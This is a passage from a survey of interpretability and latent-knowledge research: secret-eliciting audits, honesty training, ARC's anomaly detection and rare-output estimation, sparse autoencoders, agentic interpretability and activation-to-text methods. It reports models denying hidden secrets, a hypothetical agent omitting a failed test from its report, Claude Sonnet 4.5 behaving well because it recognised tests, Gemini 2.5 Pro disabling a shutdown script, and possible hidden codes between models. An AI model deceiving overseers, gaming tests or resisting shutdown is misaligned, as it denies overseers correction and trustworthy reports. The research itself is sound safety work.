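Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use its activations too. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word with both kinds of method.

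Their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tested the secret-word model alongside one that followed an encoded instruction and one that knew the user's gender. All three denied their secrets when asked. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret using one method at a time. When the auditor could question the models directly, the best black-box methods let it guess the instruction and the gender correctly more than 90% of the time, but they worked much less well on the secret word. White-box methods usually improved on the auditor's unaided guesses, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain the secret.

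They also found that small training sets can make white-box methods look more effective than they are. In an earlier draft, they had trained two of the models on little except the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations and made it unrealistically easy to find. After they added unrelated conversations to the training data, the white-box methods' advantage shrank.

This test is stricter in one respect than the test with Alice and Bob. A method couldn't pass it by reporting common human beliefs, because only the experimenters knew which word a model was hiding. But the experimenters did know, and they told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Each secret was something a person could understand at once, unlike the knowledge that makes ELK difficult.

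*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models that developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, instead of models given artificial secrets. These models often state falsehoods but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. When a censored model was shown its own response as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, it judged nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes did about as well on one of the two models tested and worse on the other, but needed much less computation. The concealment is realistic, but the hidden facts are common knowledge elsewhere, so a method that reported what informed outsiders believe would score just as highly.

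### Training models to admit faults

A developer can also train the model itself to report honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The researchers then instructed the models to pursue a hidden objective alongside an ordinary task, and questioned them afterwards. The questioning detected the hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it caught every case with no false alarms. Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0.

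More general honesty training also helps, but less completely. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that this training raised honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings. Casademunt and colleagues trained one censored model on honest answers about unrelated subjects, and the share of suppressed facts it revealed over ten attempts rose from 26% to 73%. The training data didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have known them. But training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, so some of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship. No method removed every falsehood. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model to report on it, while other researchers train a separate model to put activations into words.

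All this training uses faults that the trainers can recognise. A model would do well on it whether it learned to admit whatever is wrong or only what an overseer could find out. The experiment in *Spilling the Beans* can't distinguish between the two, because the researchers wrote the hidden objectives into the prompts. A model may also leave out what nobody asks about. Anthropic researchers point out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. If Agent N left a failed test out of its report, the report might contain nothing for a detector to flag.

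## Formal explanations of a network's behaviour

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a piece of information, but not why the network gives a particular output. After the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center turned to that question. Its researchers want explanations in a mathematical form that a computer can use, even if no person can read them.

### Estimating without a proof

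Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a kind of reasoning that is common in number theory. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many pairs of twin primes, such as 11 and 13, lie below a million without listing them. A number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing is known about how the primality of x relates to that of x + 2, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities:

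P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/(ln x)².

Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Here there are several. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x and x + 2 both avoid being multiples of 3 less often than two unrelated numbers would, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and so on for larger primes. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, giving roughly 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

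The same reasoning can fail badly. It also predicts thousands of prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, an error that is corrected only when someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. A heuristic estimate of this kind allows for chance but not for connections that nobody has pointed out. A proof has to rule out every such connection, so it is usually much harder to find.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. They listed six properties it should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. They did not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate, because correcting only one of two errors that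 cancel out can make the estimate worse.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Checking every possible list would also prove such a bound, but a compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to skip most of the checking. Better understanding gave tighter bounds, but small errors with no apparent pattern added up and loosened them. A proof must allow for all these errors pointing the same way, whereas a heuristic argument can presume that they are unrelated and mostly cancel. Heuristic arguments therefore have a better chance of scaling to large networks, but they don't guarantee that their conclusions are correct.

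### The normal reason for a reassuring picture

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault whose camera a thief might tamper with. The developers start with cases where nobody has tampered with the camera, and look for an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a steady picture of a diamond. The explanation might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same. When the predictor forecasts another such picture, they test whether the same explanation accounts for it. It doesn't if a thief has covered the lens with a photograph, because the light no longer comes from the diamond.

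Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual route from a network's input to its output, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It doesn't require anyone to label examples of tampering or predict how the tampering would work.

A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, and the developers might not know which of them are bad. The Alignment Research Center proposes assuming only that the bad ones account for less than a small share, ε, of the reassuring pictures in training. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of those cases, the locks stopped a thief in 4.99%, and unnoticed tampering explains the other 0.01%. If ε is 0.1%, an explanation must cover more than 99.9% of the cases to be a possible complete list of good reasons. One that leaves out tampering covers 99.99%, so it qualifies, but one that leaves out the locks covers only 95.01%.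 The developers would reject a new plan whose picture depends on tampering and accept one whose picture depends on the locks.

However, if the training data had contained no thieves, a new defence that really protects the diamond would look just as suspicious as tampering. The centre's main reply is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree for the usual reason, that the diamond is there, but when a thief fakes both readings, they agree only because of the thief's plan. The test could accept a new cause for each reading, as long as the two still agreed for the usual reason. The centre put this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

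It also argues that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, and that in some applications people could examine whatever the test flags. Such examination would help less with Agent N's report, because the reviewers might not be able to tell a harmless new method from a harmful one.

A model that has been scheming all along poses another difficulty. It may normally behave well because doing so serves its plans, and it could betray its developers for the same reason. The centre hopes that the mechanisms behind the two behaviours will still differ in detail. In training, the model consistently decides to answer honestly, and its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, but later they vary with its strategy.

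None of this is close to a working method. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that the centre has mostly set it aside for now. Cruder detectors flag unusual activations without explaining them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several on models trained to behave differently in different contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

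### Harmful outputs too rare to sample

The centre's other main application is estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing might never reveal the failure, but it would become common once 2032 arrived.

Understanding a model's structure could greatly reduce the computation needed for such estimates. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. If each holds on one input in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to estimate the combined probability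 directly.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator that missed this correlation would make a dangerous model look extremely safe. Another weakness is that a model more capable than the detector might fool it.

Hilton and Gabriel Wu had tested simpler methods in 2024, estimating how often language models with one to four layers would produce a particular rare word or word fragment. Hilton reports that both kinds of method did better than plain random sampling, but searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations.

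### Beating random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. To stop the explanation from simply stating this average, the centre requires it to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

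The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, it must derive its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for every other input until it received an explanation of why the outputs were 1. This would be unreasonably cautious for most programs, but it makes more sense for a model that may be scheming, because such a model could behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

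*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, for one simple class of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. The MLPs in the paper were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The method, cumulant propagation, calculates the average activations layer by layer without running any inputs through the network. It also calculates how the activations vary together and, at higher settings, how their distribution departs from a normal one. Each further level of detail takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, makes the estimate more accurate.

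For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the method can provably reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide with the more common ReLU activation function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the code often takes longer to run than sampling.

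The method did especially well on rare outputs. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would usually include no such event. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to match a random larger one by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The eventual aim is to train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data.

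The Alignment Research Center then invited outsiders to improve on these methods in a contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it said it expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The contest used deeper random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, these had 32 layers of 256 neurons in the first phase and 16 layers of 1,024 in the second, which closed on 17 October 2026.

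*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry that scored about four times better than the sampling reference. It used a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, chosen without looking at the network's weights, so it is a cleverer form of testing rather than an explanation of the network. But this is a single entry, and according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the published methods are a heavily selected sample, so the best methods may be quite different.

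### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update an explanation every time training changes the weights. The paper's method won't do this, because it ignores the specific, complicated dependencies between neurons that training can create. The centre wants to record such structure as it forms, since it may be impossible to recover after training. Most cryptographers believe, for example, that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input.

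Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain formally. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers used the weights of one network, which has 10 parameters and takes lists of two numbers, to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand another network with 32 parameters.

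A third network has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one number left out. Using this idea, they hand-built a larger network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons remain unexplained, and nobody at the Alignment Research Center could derive its accuracy as efficiently as sampling can measure it. The centre would regard doing so as a major breakthrough, even though the network is billions of times smaller than the largest language models.

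Language models also learn from data that nobody can specify mathematically. No analysis of the weights can establish, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The Alignment Research Center accepts sampling for such questions. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, but that nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. It still needs a method for separating facts about the data from facts about the model.

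Paul Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have studied. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a developer could explain a network for roughly the cost of training it. He gives the second less than even odds, and puts the chance that the centre achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still considers the plan the best single backup, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

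If the plan succeeded, the company assessing Agent N+1 could estimate the probability that a thorough investigation of Agent N's report would find something badly wrong, without carrying out the investigation. Its reviewers would not get an explanation they could read. Christiano expects the probability to jump when a model starts to misbehave, but it would stay low if the model had hidden the problem so well that no investigation would find it, as in the tampered camera example. To handle such cases, the company would need to identify what normally causes its observations, and Christiano calls his ideas for doing so "far from a complete story".

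## Automated explanations of neurons, features and circuits

In most work on automated interpretability, AI models write and test explanations in ordinary language, such as "responds to words about snow". The explanations Christiano hopes for would instead let a computer estimate how a network behaves, but a reviewer could not read them.

### Explaining one neuron at a time

The best-known early attempt was *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and it outputs one number for each word or word fragment that the network reads. The method has four steps:

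1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect the passages on which the neuron's output is highest.
2. Show a language model these passages with the neuron's outputs, and ask it for a short explanation of what sets the neuron off.
3. Give another model only the explanation and some passages, and have it predict the neuron's output on each word.
4. Score the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real outputs.

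The score is a correlation. If x stands for the real outputs, y for the predictions, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

The score equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real outputs, and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. The table shows an invented neuron's outputs for six words, with the predictions that two rival explanations might produce.

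| | fresh | snow | covered | the | ski | slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Predicted from "words about snow" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Predicted from "words about winter sports" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

For the first explanation, r is 98/√(86 × 120), or about 0.96. The second scores 0.58, mainly because it misses "snow".

Real neurons did much worse than this one. Cammarata (2026), who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

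A good score can mislead. If the neuron also responds weakly to poetry, the passages with the highest outputs may not include any poetry. Scores also depend on the mix of high-output and random passages. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes a case in which GPT-4's explanations were good enough to distinguish high-output passages from random ones, but did not explain why the output varied from word to word within a passage.

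### Why researchers moved to sparse autoencoders

One possible reason for the poor results was that neurons are the wrong unit to explain. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading theory of why they exist, called superposition, was that a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread showed that this can arise naturally in training if each concept is relevant to only a small part of the data. Anthropic called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" to understanding language models.

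A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation a as a sum of learned components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the standard design, it computes

f = ReLU(Wa + b) and â = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and â is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

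‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original, and the second penalises using many features.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but the network tracks three concepts. Cats push the activation towards (1, 0), cars towards (0, 1) and poetry towards (0.7, 0.7). When the activation is (0.7, 0.7), the SAE could represent it as poetry at strength 1, or as cats and cars at strength 0.7 each. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for poetry and 1.4 for the pair, so the SAE outputs poetry. This is usually right if few texts are about both cats and cars, but it is wrong for the texts that are.

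Researchers can explain a feature with the same four steps they use for a neuron. Some tests use less compute by skipping the word-by-word prediction. In detection, a model receives an explanation and a set of passages and predicts which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some words highlighted and predicts whether those words activate the feature.

These tests don't cover whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is an extrapolation, and SAEs have changed since. But someone could explain every feature of such an SAE correctly and still be describing a much weaker model than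 the one under study.

### Agents that test their own explanations

In the original loop, the model that writes the explanation cannot test it. A human researcher who suspected that a neuron responded to snow would try sentences about ice or white paint and revise the explanation. MAIA, a system Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this method to image models. Its agent can generate an image, edit one detail and check whether the neuron's output changes.

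*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its agents write new sequences to test a hypothesis, then revise it based on how the feature responds. On hard-to-interpret SAE features, its explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque responded to words expressing conceptual parallelism. Some features that looked meaningless may therefore just have been too complicated to explain on the first attempt.

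*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also automates the search for features worth explaining. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, one agent runs prompts in several languages through the model, groups them by their activations, and looks for features that are much more active on the Spanish ones. For a given feature, a second agent writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar texts that should not. It scores each hypothesis about the feature on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises the hypothesis where it scored worst.

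They tested this on features from Google's Gemma 2 models, giving the second agent up to four rounds of revision. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, a revised explanation beat the original for 64% of 1,600 features. The figure was 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if four revisions and the original were all equally good, one of the revisions would still score highest about 80% of the time. The agent also received its scores while revising, so it could learn to tailor its explanations to the measures.

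Individual cases are more convincing. The original explanation of one feature was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent found that the feature mainly responded to informal French, which happened to be common in the troubleshooting texts. For another feature, explanations as different as computer code and medical research did about equally well, and the system reported that it had found no single meaning.

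### Six circuits that experts had already explained

A description of one feature explains little about how a model carries out a task, so researchers also study circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Explanations of circuits are harder to judge than explanations of single features because they describe both what each part does and how the parts fit together. One obvious test is whether an AI agent can reproduce what human experts have published.

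In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this on six circuits. In the best-known task, indirect object identification, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Experts had studied this task in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The other four tasks were comparing numbers, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and keeping track of which box holds what. The circuits ranged from 8 attention heads in GPT-2 Small to 64 in LLaMA-7B, and the experts had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups by function.

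The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in each circuit and 20 example prompts. It could see which words an attention head draws information from, and which next word the model's intermediate activations already predicted. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt to see how the model's answer changes. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component before giving a final explanation. Claude then sorted the components into groups, and GPT-5 matched the explanations with the experts' explanations.

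The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts. The same was true of a simpler system in which Claude explained each component in one pass from a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to question this apparent success.

The experts' explanations may be wrong or incomplete. Experts had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. The agent would lose points for this finding on a benchmark that treats the published label as correct.

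Comparing only final answers also hides how a system reached them. The agent tested whether an attention head that seemed to handle giving also responded to talking, or to companies instead of people. The one-pass system could not run any tests, yet it received similar scores. A reviewer relying on an agent's explanation of Agent N+1 would want to know whether the agent had tried to disprove that explanation.

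The most serious problem is memorisation. When asked directly, Claude could list components of GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects and describe their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude's output during the study never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly used different words from the original paper. On the boxes task, Claude guessed a procedure close to the published one without claiming to know the findings.

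Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the tool results with scrambled versions of those results. Performance dropped substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so the systems were not relying on memory alone. With less noise, performance barely changed, perhaps because Claude remembered the answers or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

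### Swapping parts instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure of the distance between two attention heads that needs no published answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately swap the weights that determine what it passes on, and measure how much the model's predictions change each time. The distance is the average of the two changes.

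In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. For each head, let s be its average distance to its own group and t its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (t − s)/max(s, t), which ranges from −1 to 1. With s = 0.1 and t = 0.4, the score is 0.75. The table gives the average scores for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way.

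| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. On the coloured objects task, even the experts' groups score close to zero, so either their members have little in common or the measure misses what they share. The measure also ignores the text of an explanation, so an agent could group the right heads, describe their function wrongly and still get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

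### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

These difficulties have contributed to a disagreement about whether researchers should try to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead choose specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and judge its work by results on those problems.

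The main evidence was the team's experience with SAEs, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had expected classifiers built from SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The errors in reconstructing activations showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. The team still found SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

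It also included examples where partial understanding was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

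The Google DeepMind team does not rule out that complete explanation could succeed with more time. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that choosing projects by their predicted usefulness steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that this might be true, but thinks too many researchers already follow their curiosity.

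In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Almost no neurons had seemed interpretable in the last layer of the image model that supplied the early examples of superposition. He retrained that model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are now easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron as having two "poles", because its output can be positive or negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

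Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities as extensions of a neuron's original meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, researchers could study networks directly, without an SAE's imperfect copy. He calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on how weak an output can be and still count, and on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one.

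Other work supports parts of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe circuits about as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates did not mention John, so a description based only on inputs can miss a simple function. Shone and Dunlap also report, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers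 trained on labelled examples.

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining a single prediction may still involve a great many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, so only a few matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that their sparsity figures come from one model, where keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts tested raised prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A full account of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow.

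The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for nonsense, malicious prompts, or patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an untested situation, where a neuron's usual meaning may be a poor guide.

Anthropic, where much of the work on SAEs began, announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus primarily on fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are mostly practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can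 learn less from what it writes. Investigators also need to know what models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These reasons make other work more urgent but are not evidence against Cammarata's claim about neurons.

How much a company needs to explain depends on what it wants to establish about Agent N+1. Understanding a few components and checking them by experiment may be enough to find out why the model cheated on one test. To rule out scheming, the company would need reason to believe that no hidden objective depends on the few per cent of neurons that nobody understands, or on combinations of neurons that look harmless individually.

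## Translating activations into text, and auditing agents

Describing a network one neuron at a time produces many small descriptions that someone must then combine. Some researchers instead train a language model to read a whole activation and describe its contents in ordinary language. A reviewer could then ask what Agent N was representing when it dropped an experiment from its report, without first finding the right neurons.

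### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, the target, which researchers fine-tune to accept the target's activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

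h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added part as long as h, so activations of any size arrive at a similar strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the target's behaviour. In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the activations it received, a task that requires no labels and so works with any text.

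Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. The oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet they named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the encoded instruction they scored 59%, compared with 52%. The best black-box method still beat the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

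An oracle can also score well without reading anything hidden, by using the activation to reconstruct the text the target was processing and then answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this possibility, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by fine-tuning models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then showing them only a name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have read a few of them from the activations.

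Another weakness is that nothing in the training taught the oracles to express uncertainty. They often answer when they have little to go on.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle learns to answer questions from examples with known answers, but nobody has a list of correct answers about what a model is thinking. Anthropic researchers found a way to train without one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt, training minimises the average of

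‖h − R(z)‖².

Both models begin as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. A fresh copy can't do either job because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers gave both models some initial training. Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

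The next stage trains the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards, so training makes them more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions through ordinary supervised training.

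The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8. So a few hundred words can capture most of the variance between activations, though a fifth to two-fifths of it is still missing.

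This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became unreadable while the FVE kept rising. The two models might also develop a private code inside normal-looking prose. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

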